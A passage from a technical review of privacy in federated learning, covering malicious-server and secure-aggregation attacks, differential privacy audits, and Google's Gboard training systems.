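Both Du and colleagues and Valadi and colleagues exclude malicious servers from their studies because they expect clients to notice a doctored model. That expectation largely holds for the early attacks. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) points out that standard software raises an error, or ignores the extra layer, when the server sends weights for a layer that the client's own model lacks. This protects a hospital that keeps its own copy of the architecture, but not a phone that runs whatever training program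 the server sends. Wang and Li also found that an earlier check, which looks for one example dominating the gradient, caught the attack by Wen and colleagues but missed the one by Fowl and colleagues, which scored near 0 against an alarm threshold of 1.

Newer attacks are harder to spot because the server trains the malicious weights instead of writing them by hand. SEER, from 2024, trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, which cancels the gradients of all images except one with a chosen property, such as the darkest in the batch. The attack works on batches of 512. Wang and Li argue that it depends on BatchNorm, which lets the model compare images within a batch, and that several local steps overwrite the planted weights. Both limits are real, but they apply only to SEER. Geminio, from 2025, lets the attacker describe the wanted images in words, such as "human faces". It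 then uses a model that matches images with text to help raise the loss on those images, so that their gradients dominate.

Carletti and colleagues tested SEER, Geminio and two recent handcrafted attacks against checks that a client can run itself. For the handcrafted attacks, the client looks for layers whose neurons are nearly identical or proportional. For the trained attacks, SEER and Geminio, the client uses its own data to compare the new model's losses and gradient sizes with those of the last model it trained. The checks caught every attack in all 22 set-ups. In one set-up with 10 clients, they raised a false alarm in 34% of honest rounds, which stricter thresholds reduced to about 4%. At that lower rate, if a server attacks once in 200 rounds, a client would still see about eight false alarms for each real attack. That is tolerable if the client only sits out the round, but it is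 too many false alarms to justify accusing a server.

This is good evidence that clients can detect the attacks published so far. The checks would probably also flag *No More Guessing*, since it gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights. But as in most tests of structural defences, nobody had designed the attacks to evade the checks. A server that knew about the checks could train its model to keep losses and gradient sizes normal. *MAUI* (2025), an attack on clients that train only the classification layer, already requires the server's weights to pass an anomaly detector.

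The tests are also simulations, so they show what clients could detect, not what clients check in practice. *No More Guessing* assumes that clients check nothing. Hospitals with their own data teams could easily run these tests, but phone owners depend on software that the server's operator usually writes.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates, usually by using masks that cancel out. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed size, so each masked update looks like a random number.

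Suppose three clients have updates of 5, 7 and 3, and arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first and second share the mask 40, the first and third share 81, and the second and third share 26. The first client sends 5 + 40 + 81, which wraps to 26. The second sends 7 - 40 + 26, which wraps to 93, and the third sends 3 - 81 - 26, which wraps to 96. The server adds 26, 93 and 96 to get 215, which wraps to 15, the sum of the three updates.

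The masks hide individual updates well. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), an attacker tried to identify training images from one client's update. About 60 to 70% of the images it picked were training images when the update was unmasked, and about 50% when it was masked, no better than chance.

But the masks cancel completely, so the sum contains no noise. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) explains that a participant in a group of pharmaceutical companies can still find out that one of them trained on a particular compound, but can't tell which one as long as all of them take part in every round. That may be enough to protect trade secrets, but it doesn't protect a patient if the training data covers only people with one disease, because knowing that some hospital used the patient's record reveals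 the diagnosis.

The sum hides a record only as well as the other clients' updates happen to cover it. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) lists a paper by Ngo, Östman, Durisi and Graell i Amat whose title states the conclusion, *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. A rough calculation shows why size matters here. Suppose the server wants to know which of two possible updates a client sent, and treats the other $K-1$ updates as noise. If all $p$ entries vary independently and by similar amounts, the two possibilities differ by about

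$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{K-1}}$$

standard deviations of that noise. For ResNet-18 and 1,000 clients, this is about 108, so the server could tell them apart almost with certainty. Real entries are correlated, the server's knowledge of the other updates is imperfect, and one record changes an update far less than this, so actual attacks do worse. Even so, adding more clients is a weak defence when the model has millions of parameters.

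A server can learn more by watching several rounds. If it knows who took part in each, it can treat the sums as equations and try to solve for each client's contribution. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that recovering a few linear features of each update gives more accurate membership inference than trying to recover the whole update.

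### Sums that contain only one client

A malicious server can also defeat secure aggregation in a single round. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that the server can send the genuine model to one target and a doctored model, whose gradient is always zero, to everyone else. A ReLU layer that never activates has this effect, for example, because no error signal passes back through it. Since the other clients contribute only zeros, the sum the server receives is the target's gradient.

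The attack works regardless of the number of clients, even if the cryptography is perfect. Secure aggregation assumes that an attacker cannot influence honest clients' inputs, but here the inputs are updates computed from a model the attacker chose. In a subtler version, the server modifies the target's model so that the gradient of a few parameters, as few as two out of millions, is non-zero only if the target's batch has a chosen property. The other clients' models always give a zero gradient for those parameters, so the summed gradient for them is the target's own.

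Clients could block both versions by checking that they all received the same model. This check would not stop the threshold attack, because the server can send every client the same doctored model. With enough thresholds, the server can pick out single examples from a sum over many clients, although it may not know whose they are.

### Sums in a network without a server

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant, or node, trains its own copy of the model and averages it with those of its neighbours in a network. Secure aggregation lets a node see only the weighted average. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Topology Betrays Privacy* that some nodes can undo this averaging by pooling what they see, without breaking the protocol.

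The simplest case needs no special method. A node with only one neighbour knows its own model and its own weight in the average, so it can subtract its share and recover the neighbour's model. When several honest nodes contribute to each average, the colluding nodes face the equation

$$Y = W X$$

in which they know the averages $Y$ but neither the mixing weights $W$ nor the honest nodes' models $X$. The weights are fractions, so multiplying by a common denominator turns them into small whole numbers, and the same few numbers mix every parameter of the model. Lattice reduction, a code-breaking technique that searches for short whole-number vectors, produces a list of candidates for $W$. Each candidate gives a solution for $X$. In the first round, all nodes start from the same weights, so subtracting those weights gives each honest node's exact update, ready for gradient inversion.

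The attack needs at least as many colluding nodes as honest ones in the part of the network under attack, and the colluding nodes must see different mixtures. In a fully connected network with equal mixing weights, every node sees the same average, so the attack can't separate the individual models. In tests with 10 nodes and 20 links, the candidates included all the true weights in 98% of trials when 60% of the nodes colluded, but there were about 1,500 candidates on average, compared with about 18 when 80% colluded. With 20 nodes, 40 links and 70% colluding, the success rate fell to 72%.

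Six colluding hospitals out of ten would be unusual, and the lattice attack's computation grows exponentially with the number of honest nodes. The attack is therefore mainly a concern for sparse networks. The subtraction attack is a more immediate risk because it needs only one badly connected neighbour.

### Where the noise has to be

Differential privacy can bound what all of these attacks reveal, because the attacker only analyses the data they receive. But the noise must be added before the attacker receives that data.

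| Attack | What the attacker sees | Where the noise must enter |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored model, no secure aggregation | Each client's update | On the client, in full, before sending |
| Inference from an exact sum | The sum | In shares from the clients, or inside trusted hardware |
| Different models for different clients | A sum with only one real update | The same, with enough honest clients adding their shares |
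| Colluding neighbours | Several averages that include the same model | On each node, or inside every average, with the budget counted over all of them |

Noise shares still protect a client's update against the attack by Pasquini and colleagues. Secure aggregation alone hides the update by summing it with the other clients' updates, which the server can set to zero. A noise share doesn't depend on the model, so 999 clients with zero updates still send their noise, and the sum contains the target's clipped update plus the full amount of noise. To reduce that noise, the server would need fake clients that leave out their shares.

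Wang and Li write that commonly used differential privacy is ineffective against SEER. A correct guarantee holds whatever weights the server chooses, so this failure means the budget was too large to rule out reconstruction, the noise was added too late, or nobody had calculated a budget.

The experiments by Yu and colleagues show that an attack's success can be a misleading way to compare defences. When each node added noise to its own model, colluders could still undo the averaging, but they recovered only a model that was already noisy, and the differential privacy guarantee covers anything they do with it. Noise added to the average stopped the original attack, although a more tolerant version still found 25 to 50% of the true weights. Attack success alone would make noise on the average look like the better defence.

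The client must also control the clipping and the noise. Takagi and Hasegawa define privacy against a malicious server by fixing what the clients compute and letting the server do anything. A phone that runs whatever program the server sends has no fixed computation, so the server can send a program that leaves out the noise.

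## Measured leakage compared with proved bounds

A server that leaves out the noise, or adds too little, produces a model that looks much like any other. One way to detect this is to attack the system and measure what leaks. Researchers compare the measured leakage with the proved epsilon, and run the same attacks on defences that have no proved bound.

### Lower and upper bounds

A proof and an attack limit the true leakage from opposite sides. The proof gives an upper bound. The attack gives a lower bound, because the system leaks at least what the attack recovered. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, explain how to put both on the scale of epsilon. Leaving out delta, a membership attack with a given true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) shows that

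$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

An attack that identifies 20% of the training records and wrongly accuses 0.1% of the others shows an epsilon of at least ln(200), or 5.3. If the proved epsilon is 8, the true value lies between 5.3 and 8. If the proved epsilon is 2, the proof or the program contains a mistake.

A structural defence has only a lower bound on leakage, measured by attacks. When the attack fails, that bound is zero, and the true leakage could still be any amount. The true epsilon is often infinite. A client that sends one exact gradient of all its data adds no randomness, so a server that knows every record except Anna's can compute the gradient with and without hers and see which one matches. No architecture prevents this if Anna's record changes the gradient at all. Structural defences can therefore be justified only against attackers who know less,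 and for those attackers there is usually no proved upper or lower limit on leakage.

### A defence that exposes one person

Aerni and colleagues use a deliberately absurd defence, "name and shame", to show how a test can miss a complete leak. The defence publishes a single digit, which is 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 if it was not, so everyone else is safe.

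The usual test runs a membership attack on every record in a dataset $D$ and reports the share of training records it identifies. Only one record gives anything away here, so

$$\mathrm{TPR} \;\le\; \mathrm{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

If a defence gives away one person's record and fully protects the rest, an attack on 50,000 records has a true positive rate of at most 0.102% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is hardly better than guessing. Adding more records to the test improves the defence's score further but does not protect that person.

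Real models have records like this too. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Across the dataset, the attack identified 4% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the most vulnerable image, it was right 99.9% of the time at the same false positive rate. The most exposed images had wrong labels or showed something unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

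Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues plant 500 canaries and train 64 models, each including a random half of the canaries. The result depends heavily on the choice of canary. With 500 random images, the attack would again identify about 4%. With the 500 most vulnerable real images, it identified only 63%, because vulnerability falls off quickly after the first few. Images with random wrong labels came close to the 99.9% rate for the most vulnerable real image, because a model can learn a random label only by memorising it, and memorising one canary doesn't help it learn the next.

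### Five unproved defences and a noisy baseline

Aerni and colleagues then rebuilt five defences that have no privacy guarantee and tuned each to give as much privacy as possible while keeping at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They started from LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), which trains comparison models with and without a record and checks which group the target model resembles. The table shows how often the attack identified canaries suited to each defence, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

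| Defence | How it works | Canaries | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains for cautious predictions and randomises the confidence it reports | Wrong labels | Roughly 30–70% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss above a floor | Wrong labels | Roughly 30–70% |
| DFKD | Trains the released model only on synthetic images | Wrong labels | 72.2% |
| SELENA | Trains the released model on the predictions of models that never saw the record | Wrong labels, with a duplicate image in the data | 52.7% |
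| Self-supervised learning | Learns features from unlabelled images, then adds a classifier | Images from another collection | Up to 65% |

Two of the defences each needed a new attack. HAMP scrambles the confidence values that LiRA uses, so the adapted attack uses only the predicted labels for 18 shifted or mirrored copies of the image. On ordinary images, this almost tripled the success rate from 2.1%. For self-supervised learning, the attack distorts an image in two ways and compares the features, which are more alike if the image was in the training data. This tripled the success rate for an attacker with access to the part of the model that extracts features, but raised it only from 5.8% to 7.1% for an attacker who saw only the final output.

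SELENA came with a partial proof that its group of models reveals nothing about a record to someone who queries it only about that record. But if the data contain a mislabelled image and a near copy of it, the wrong label can leak through the prediction for the copy. With mislabelled canaries alone, the attack had a success rate of 13.8%. Adding near copies raised this to 52.7%, even though the copy was missing from the training data half the time. When the copy was always included, the attack was nearly perfect.

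The new tests found between 2 and more than 50 times as much leakage as tests on ordinary images. They also changed the ranking of the defences. DFKD, which had looked like one of the most private, turned out to be the second worst. The visual argument for DFKD, that the released model is trained only on synthetic pictures, resembles the argument that an update is safe because its reconstructions look like noise.

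Developers of unproved defences usually compare them with DP-SGD at a moderate epsilon, where accuracy is poor. None of the original evaluations of the five defences used a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored the guarantee. At 88% accuracy, the proved epsilon was above 3,000, and at 91% it was above 100 million, so neither proof rules out any amount of leakage. Yet the 88% model leaked a tenth as much as HAMP, the most private of the five. The 91% model leaked at most about a fifth as much as any unproved defence of similar accuracy.

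DFKD and SELENA were slightly more accurate, at 92 to 93%, but DP-SGD also failed to protect the most vulnerable records when Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to about 92%. They suggest that no defence may be able to do better at that accuracy without public data, because a theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that a classifier must memorise some rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy.

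The DP-SGD scores are only lower bounds on leakage. Aerni and colleagues attacked DP-SGD with standard LiRA because they knew of no better attack on a finished DP-SGD model, and a stronger attack could narrow its lead. They also ran all their experiments on one collection of small images.

### From finished models to updates

Except for the variant on self-supervised learning, these attackers saw only the finished model's output. A federated server sees far more, so the good result for DP-SGD with a huge epsilon does not apply to it. Weak noise from thousands of steps accumulates in a finished model and can hide a record, but an attacker who sees each step separately sees it with only that step's weak noise. If the server adds the noise itself, it sees the updates without any noise.

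Aerni and colleagues did not test architecture as a defence. They used the same network for all the defences except self-supervised learning, with small changes for DP-SGD. Their way of testing still applies to architecture, though. In Du and colleagues' gradient inversion tests, average scores also hid how exposed the worst-affected images in a batch were. The random module PRECODE did worse than plain noise at the same accuracy once an attack was adapted to it, as did the five defences that Aerni and colleagues tested.

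### How close audits come to the proved epsilon

An audit applies the same logic to a system that has a proved privacy bound. Early audits trained a model thousands of times, with and without a canary, and counted how often an attacker could tell the difference. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) cut the number of training runs to two by treating every step of DP-SGD as a separate experiment.

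Their strongest auditor inserts a canary gradient with a single nonzero coordinate, equal to the clipping threshold $C$. After each step, the auditor reads that coordinate of the noisy sum. In units of $C$, the reading is normally distributed around 1 if the canary was in the batch and around 0 if not. Because the auditor knows the shape of the noise, it can estimate epsilon from about 1,000 readings instead of about 100 million.

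The table gives the results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, using two statistical methods. The first makes fewer assumptions.

| Proved epsilon | Audited, confidence interval | Audited, Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

The proved bound is therefore close to the actual leakage when an attacker sees every step and can insert any gradient. Architecture made almost no difference to leakage under this attack. At a proved epsilon of 8, the Bayesian estimate of epsilon was 7.09 for the wide residual network and 7.12 for a plain convolutional network.

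Architecture affected measured leakage only when the auditor was weaker. When the auditor could insert images but not gradients, measured leakage still came close to the proved bound for the residual network but fell well short of it for the plain network. When the auditor saw only the final model, the estimate dropped to about 1.6 for the residual network and was lower still for the other models. Someone who ran only the weaker audits could conclude that the plain network protects its data, although the strongest audit measured the same leakage in both networks.

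With inserted images, the first 250 steps also gave a higher estimate than all 2,500. This agrees with the gradient inversion experiments in which early rounds leaked most.

Nasr and colleagues also tested clipping without noise, which some had suspected would give protection by itself. They trained 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without. Even for an auditor who saw only the final model, the lower bound on epsilon was between 23.4 and 41.0, depending on the threshold, and the highest value the experiment could have measured was 44.0.

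Audits can also catch faulty programs. Nasr and colleagues planted errors in software that claimed an epsilon of 1.27. When the software clipped the batch average instead of each gradient, the audit showed an epsilon above 35. The audit also caught a version that drew its noise from only 100 possible patterns, and one that added slightly too little noise, giving a true epsilon of 1.57. Earlier audits missed that last error even when the true epsilon was 2.17. But this audit examines the noise and the clipping, so it would probably miss errors in how a program samples its batches.

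### Audits in a single run

Even two training runs are too many for a company that trains for weeks on its customers' phones. Steinke and colleagues therefore plant many canaries in a single run. They toss a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train once, and guess the tosses from the model. Ignoring delta, the chance of guessing each toss correctly is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the limit for any two equally likely possibilities, so too many correct guesses would contradict a small epsilon.

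If 800 out of 1,000 guesses are correct, Steinke and colleagues' formula gives an epsilon of at least about 1.2, with 95% confidence. Even 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,000 would give a lower bound of only about 5.8, so the number of canaries limits the epsilon that the audit can detect. In their CIFAR-10 test, an audit with access to every training step gave a lower bound of 1.8, compared with a proved upper bound of 4.

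Later work has tried to close this gap. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant that gives better estimates, in which the auditor splits the canaries into small groups, trains on one from each, and guesses which one it was. *UniAud* (2025) reports that single-run audits of the final model are still much looser than those with access to the training steps, and may understate the real risk. Part of the reason is that a single run can't support the strongest membership attacks. LiRA, for example, needs a set of comparison models, which a single run does not provide, so auditors usually rank canaries by their loss instead (*Detectability without Interference*, 2026).

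### An audit of federated training

*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit that needs no knowledge of the data or the model. It adds canary clients, each of which sends its own fixed random update whenever it takes part. In a model with millions of weights, a random update is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so the cosine between an unused canary's update and the final model is close to zero, typically about 0.0005 for 4.1 million weights. Canaries that took part have slightly larger cosines, and the audit estimates epsilon from the size of this shift.

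The experiment used a word-prediction model trained on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, with 341,000 clients that each took part once. Adding 1,000 canaries lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. There were two simulated attackers, one that saw the noisy sum from every round and one that saw only the final model.

| Proved epsilon | Estimate, every round | Estimate, final model only |
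|---|---|---|
| None (clipping only) | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

At a proved epsilon of 100, the same training run appears nearly unprotected against one attacker and well protected against the other. Andrew and colleagues say that these figures are estimates, not bounds, which is clear from the estimate of 382 where the proved epsilon is 300. A low estimate means that this particular attack would do badly. The estimates also rose steeply when canaries took part in training two, four or eight times, and real clients often take part more than once.

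### Attackers who see only the final model

The gap between the two columns might mean that the proof is too pessimistic when only the final model is public, or that auditors lack a good attack on final models. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, approach the question with a calculation that is exact in one simple case. If the loss is a linear function of the weights, a record's gradient never changes during training, so the final model contains only the sum of its contributions and the sum of the noise. For $T$ steps, a sampling rate of $q$ and noise of size $\sigma$, the attacker has to tell apart

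$$\mathrm{Binomial}(T, q) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 T) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 T)$$

The binomial term is the number of times training used the record, which is about 10 for 1,000 steps with a 1% sample. With a $\sigma$ of 0.5, the noise summed over all steps has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √1000, or about 16, so the record shifts the final model by only about 0.6 standard deviations. An attacker who can observe every step sees a shift of two standard deviations in each of the ten or so steps that used the record.

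For neural networks, which are not linear, the result is a heuristic rather than a guarantee. The paper compares it with the standard proof and with audits of the final model, for an image classifier and for Google's language model Gemma 2.

| Model | Batch size | Proved epsilon | Heuristic | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| Image classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
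| Image classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches raise the proved epsilon considerably but barely change the heuristic estimate or the audit result. Large batches, which developers use to keep epsilon low, may therefore matter less than developers think if people see only the final model.

The heuristic can also underestimate leakage. *The Last Iterate Advantage* describes a model and a dataset that together store a trace of every training step in the final weights. The leakage measured by auditing that final model matched the standard proved bound. The paper calls the example highly artificial, which is fair for a developer who trains honestly, but a malicious server in federated learning can choose the model and supply data through fake clients.

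Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a less artificial method. They audited only the final model, after training from the worst possible starting weights. The proof allows any starting weights, and in federated learning the server chooses them. With a proved bound of ε = 10, they measured 7.21 for handwritten digits and 6.95 for CIFAR-10 when training on 1,000 records, and 6.48 and 4.96 on the full datasets.

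These low estimates for final models therefore don't apply to a federated server, which sees every round. Somebody who controls many phones could also collect most versions of the model. Andrew and colleagues argue that the final-model assumption is realistic when a company simulates federated training on data it already holds, or when trusted hardware hides everything but the result.

### Very large privacy budgets

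Some researchers argue that a weak guarantee is much better than none. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) trained medical imaging models at a range of privacy budgets and compared their performance with theoretical risk bounds and with the success of real reconstruction attacks. They found that reconstruction can be impossible even at very large budgets, with hardly any drop in performance. They therefore call training on sensitive data without any differential privacy "negligent".

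This agrees with Aerni and colleagues' DP-SGD results, and with the very large epsilons that Hayes and colleagues' reconstruction attack needed. But at such budgets the protection is again empirical. At an epsilon of 100, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ in the simple bound on reconstruction has 44 digits, so the bound gives no useful limit. Hayes and colleagues' tighter bound gives a stronger guarantee, but their attack also did far better than the previous one, so a failed reconstruction at a large budget should be interpreted with caution. Stopping reconstruction also doesn't stop membership inference.

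Weak noise still has advantages over a structural defence. It blurs every direction of the gradient equally, so an attacker cannot avoid it by switching to another layer, and a developer who needs a meaningful privacy guarantee can add more noise to the same system. The usual argument for relying on architecture is that noise reduces accuracy too much. If a little noise stops the same attacks with almost no loss of accuracy, that argument is much weaker, at least for reconstruction attacks.

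### Tabular records

Most of the architecture experiments used photographs, but hospitals and insurers mainly hold tables. *Profiling Privacy Preservation Against Gradient Inversion Attacks in Tabular Federated Learning*, by Nilsson, Engvall and colleagues, tests attacks by an honest-but-curious server on updates computed from hospital records (the MIMIC-IV database) and other tables. Viktor Valadi, who led the image study, is a co-author. The study compares fully connected networks, residual networks and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables, under both FedSGD and FedAvg. Because a FedAvg round involves much more training, the researchers attacked models that had seen the same amount of client data, rather than models trained for the same number of rounds.

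Small batches and updates computed from few distinct records leaked most. Larger batches and more aggregation reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. FT-Transformer was consistently harder to invert than models that use one-hot encoding for categories. Leakage also varied a lot among fully connected networks, depending on width, depth, activation, normalisation and dropout. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that the choice of architecture is a practical way to influence privacy for tabular data.

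That is a reasonable conclusion about the attacks they ran, and it supports choosing whichever of two equally good models leaks less. But the measured leakage is only a lower bound for each model. The exact recovery of census records in *No More Guessing* needed a malicious server, and nobody has extended that attack beyond fully connected networks.

Nilsson and colleagues' warning that an attack can score well without using the update may be more widely useful. Suppose a table has 100 yes-or-no columns and 95% of the answers in each are "no". An attacker who ignores the update and guesses "no" everywhere gets 95% of the entries right. If the columns are independent, that guess matches a complete record only 0.6% of the time. Nilsson and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the exact match rate, which is the share of records recovered without error, and to compare every score with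 what an attacker could guess without the update. The exact match rate can understate leakage, however, because it counts a record with 99 of 100 entries correct as a failure, even though that is a serious leak.

### A protocol for testing an architecture

None of the architecture comparisons described earlier meets all the conditions that follow from this evidence. A convincing test would go through seven steps.

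1. State what the attacker sees. For a federated server, that is at least each client's update in every round, unless secure aggregation or trusted hardware hides it. State too whether the server can choose the weights.

2. Build attacks for the architecture in question. That includes attacking single layers, using double precision, and looking for ways to calculate the data directly. Several attacks are necessary, because a change that helps one may not help another. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, the extra position signal raised the PSNR of one attack by 10.1 decibels and of another by 1.6, and lowered a third by 0.7. Each attack should first succeed on a model known to leak, to show that it works.

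3. Use the records most likely to leak, and enough of them. If an attack fails on ten random images, the true share of vulnerable images could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Failing on 300 brings this down to 1%, which in a project with 100,000 images is still up to 1,000. Canaries find rare leaks faster, but the right canary depends on the model. For a network with ReLU layers, it could be a record that activates neurons no other record does, and for a language model a sentence of rare words.

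4. Attack early rounds, including the first, with the weights that clients would really receive. Late rounds need a test as well if clients share batch statistics, because the X-ray attack by Hatamizadeh and colleagues worked better then.

5. Include the smallest client that the project would accept, with a single record and a single local step if the rules allow it. Results for the average client say little about this one.

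6. Report several kinds of leakage. Useful measures are the exact match rate, the quality of the best reconstruction in each batch, whether people recognise what it shows, and membership inference at a low false positive rate for the canaries. Each needs a comparison with blind guessing.

7. Train a DP-SGD model to the same accuracy and attack it in the same way, with the noise added before the server sees the update. The noise that stopped Shrikanth and colleagues' attack on text would be a starting point, once someone has calculated its budget. If this model leaks less than the architecture under test, there is no reason to rely on the architecture alone. If it leaks more, the architecture has an advantage against the attacks in the test, and the developer can add the noise to the better architecture as well.

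## Deployed systems and regulators

Google adds noise to protect the people whose typing trains Gboard, its phone keyboard, rather than relying on the architecture of its models. It has trained Gboard's language models with two systems, which differ in what a phone uploads and in how much outsiders can check.

### The first keyboard system

In the first system, phones trained on their own data and sent gradients to Google. *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, in which Google compares the two systems, explains that secure aggregation and noise shares limited what the servers could learn from these uploads. Google calculated the privacy budget for the keyboard models with DP-FTRL, which uses correlated noise and gives a guarantee that depends on how often each phone takes part.

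Google could not fully control how often each phone contributed. A phone could contribute once every 144 hours, but the number of rounds in that time depended on how many phones were idle and charging. When one English model was trained, a single phone could have joined eight of the first 5,000 rounds, with as few as 561 rounds between two contributions.

While Google trained a Japanese model for 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but finished none.

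With substantial effort, phone owners could inspect the software on their devices to check whether it applied secure aggregation, but they could not see what the servers did.

### A reassessment from outside

Suliman, Leith and Halimi studied this first system in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning* and called for more research on the model's architecture, the trust that clients must place in the server, and software flaws.

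Their example for architecture is a single list of numbers in Gboard's next-word model. The final layer had a vocabulary of 9,502 words and one bias for each. The gradient of the bias for word $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_v} = \sum_t \big(p_{t,v} - \mathbf{1}[v = \text{word typed at step } t]\big)$$

where $p_{t,v}$ is the probability that the model gave to $v$ at step $t$. Suppose someone types 600 words and the model considers all words equally likely. A word that the person never typed has a gradient of 600/9,502, or about 0.06. A word typed once has a gradient of about -0.94. The server can therefore list the typed words by looking for negative numbers. A trained model expects common words, which can cancel their count, so the attack is more likely to miss "the" than an unusual word.

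Suliman and colleagues tested this on simulated clients with 64 sentences each, giving the server only the combined update. Without the bias, the attack found fewer of the typed words as more clients joined, but with it, secure aggregation appeared to add no protection. Their measure counts the typed words the attack finds but ignores words it lists wrongly. The list also covers the whole group, so the server doesn't learn who typed what. Even so, the bias determined whether aggregation helped, and few engineers would think of including one as a privacy decision.

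Removing the bias, as they suggest, is a structural defence. It would not hide the words if clients also trained the input embedding table, because the non-zero rows in that table's update would reveal them too.

Suliman and colleagues point out that clients must trust that the server follows the protocol, that nobody designed the model to leak, that the encryption keys are genuine, that the other clients are real and that the software has no back doors. A company that deserves this much trust could instead collect the raw data, keep it in memory during training and delete it afterwards. They conclude that federated learning then adds rather little privacy.

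The researchers intercepted the traffic of one Android phone to look for software flaws. Gboard sent log messages about its training together with device identifiers. The phone also answered an eligibility check that bypassed aggregation, and the server could assign individual phones to training groups. A server with these powers could single out one phone, though the researchers did not find that Google had used any of this against users.

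They also argue that the log messages destroy the differential privacy guarantee, because Google can see who took part. That claim is too strong, because the guarantee limits what the trained model reveals about a phone's data, and a record that the phone took part does not reveal what its owner typed. But in a project that admits only patients with one disease, such a log would be a serious leak.

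### Training inside trusted hardware

Google's new system, announced in October 2026, resembles the arrangement that Suliman and colleagues offered as a comparison. Phones upload the training data itself, and training happens on Google's servers. Unlike in that arrangement, the data arrive encrypted, and the system relies on isolated hardware instead of a promise to delete them.

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the full training program and a digital fingerprint of the software that may run it.
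2. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs). It checks that the log lists both the policy and the key service's software.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
4. The key service releases decryption keys only to TEEs that run the software named in the policy.
5. The program trains the model inside the TEEs and releases only noisy versions of it.

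The key service also addresses the attack that Takagi and Hasegawa described, in which a malicious server restarts trusted hardware from an old state. It keeps a record that the operator cannot roll back. For example, if a program that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it may resume from the saved state of rounds 200 to 205. It may not resume from an earlier state, because it would then publish the model of round 200 a second time with different noise.

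Holding all the uploads in advance also lets the program plan who takes part in each round. For an English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so the program can run about 1,820 rounds before reusing any. Over 5,000 rounds, it uses each upload at most three times.

| English model after 5,000 rounds | First system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that one phone can join | 8 | 3 |
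| Fewest rounds between two contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise needed for the same privacy budget | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Coverage improved as well. For the Japanese model, 17.8 million phones uploaded data within about six days, and all of them contributed to training.

### The budgets and the typing test

Google gives its budgets in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a variant that suits normally distributed noise. If one phone's data can shift the noisy result by at most $\mu$ standard deviations of the noise, the zCDP budget is

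$$\rho = \frac{\mu^2}{2}$$

The production model for English had a budget of 0.641, and the best model from the new system had 0.215. Google describes this as three times smaller. The usual conversion to epsilon is

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With a delta of one in 100 million (less than one divided by the number of phones), epsilon falls by a little under half. The last row of the table is calculated from the shift $\mu$. It is lower than epsilon alone would allow because the calculation uses the exact shape of the noise.

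| | Production model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| zCDP budget | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Largest shift, in standard deviations | 1.13 | 0.66 |
| Epsilon | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.75% |

Even the older budget provably leaves an attacker little chance of telling whether one phone's data were in the training set.

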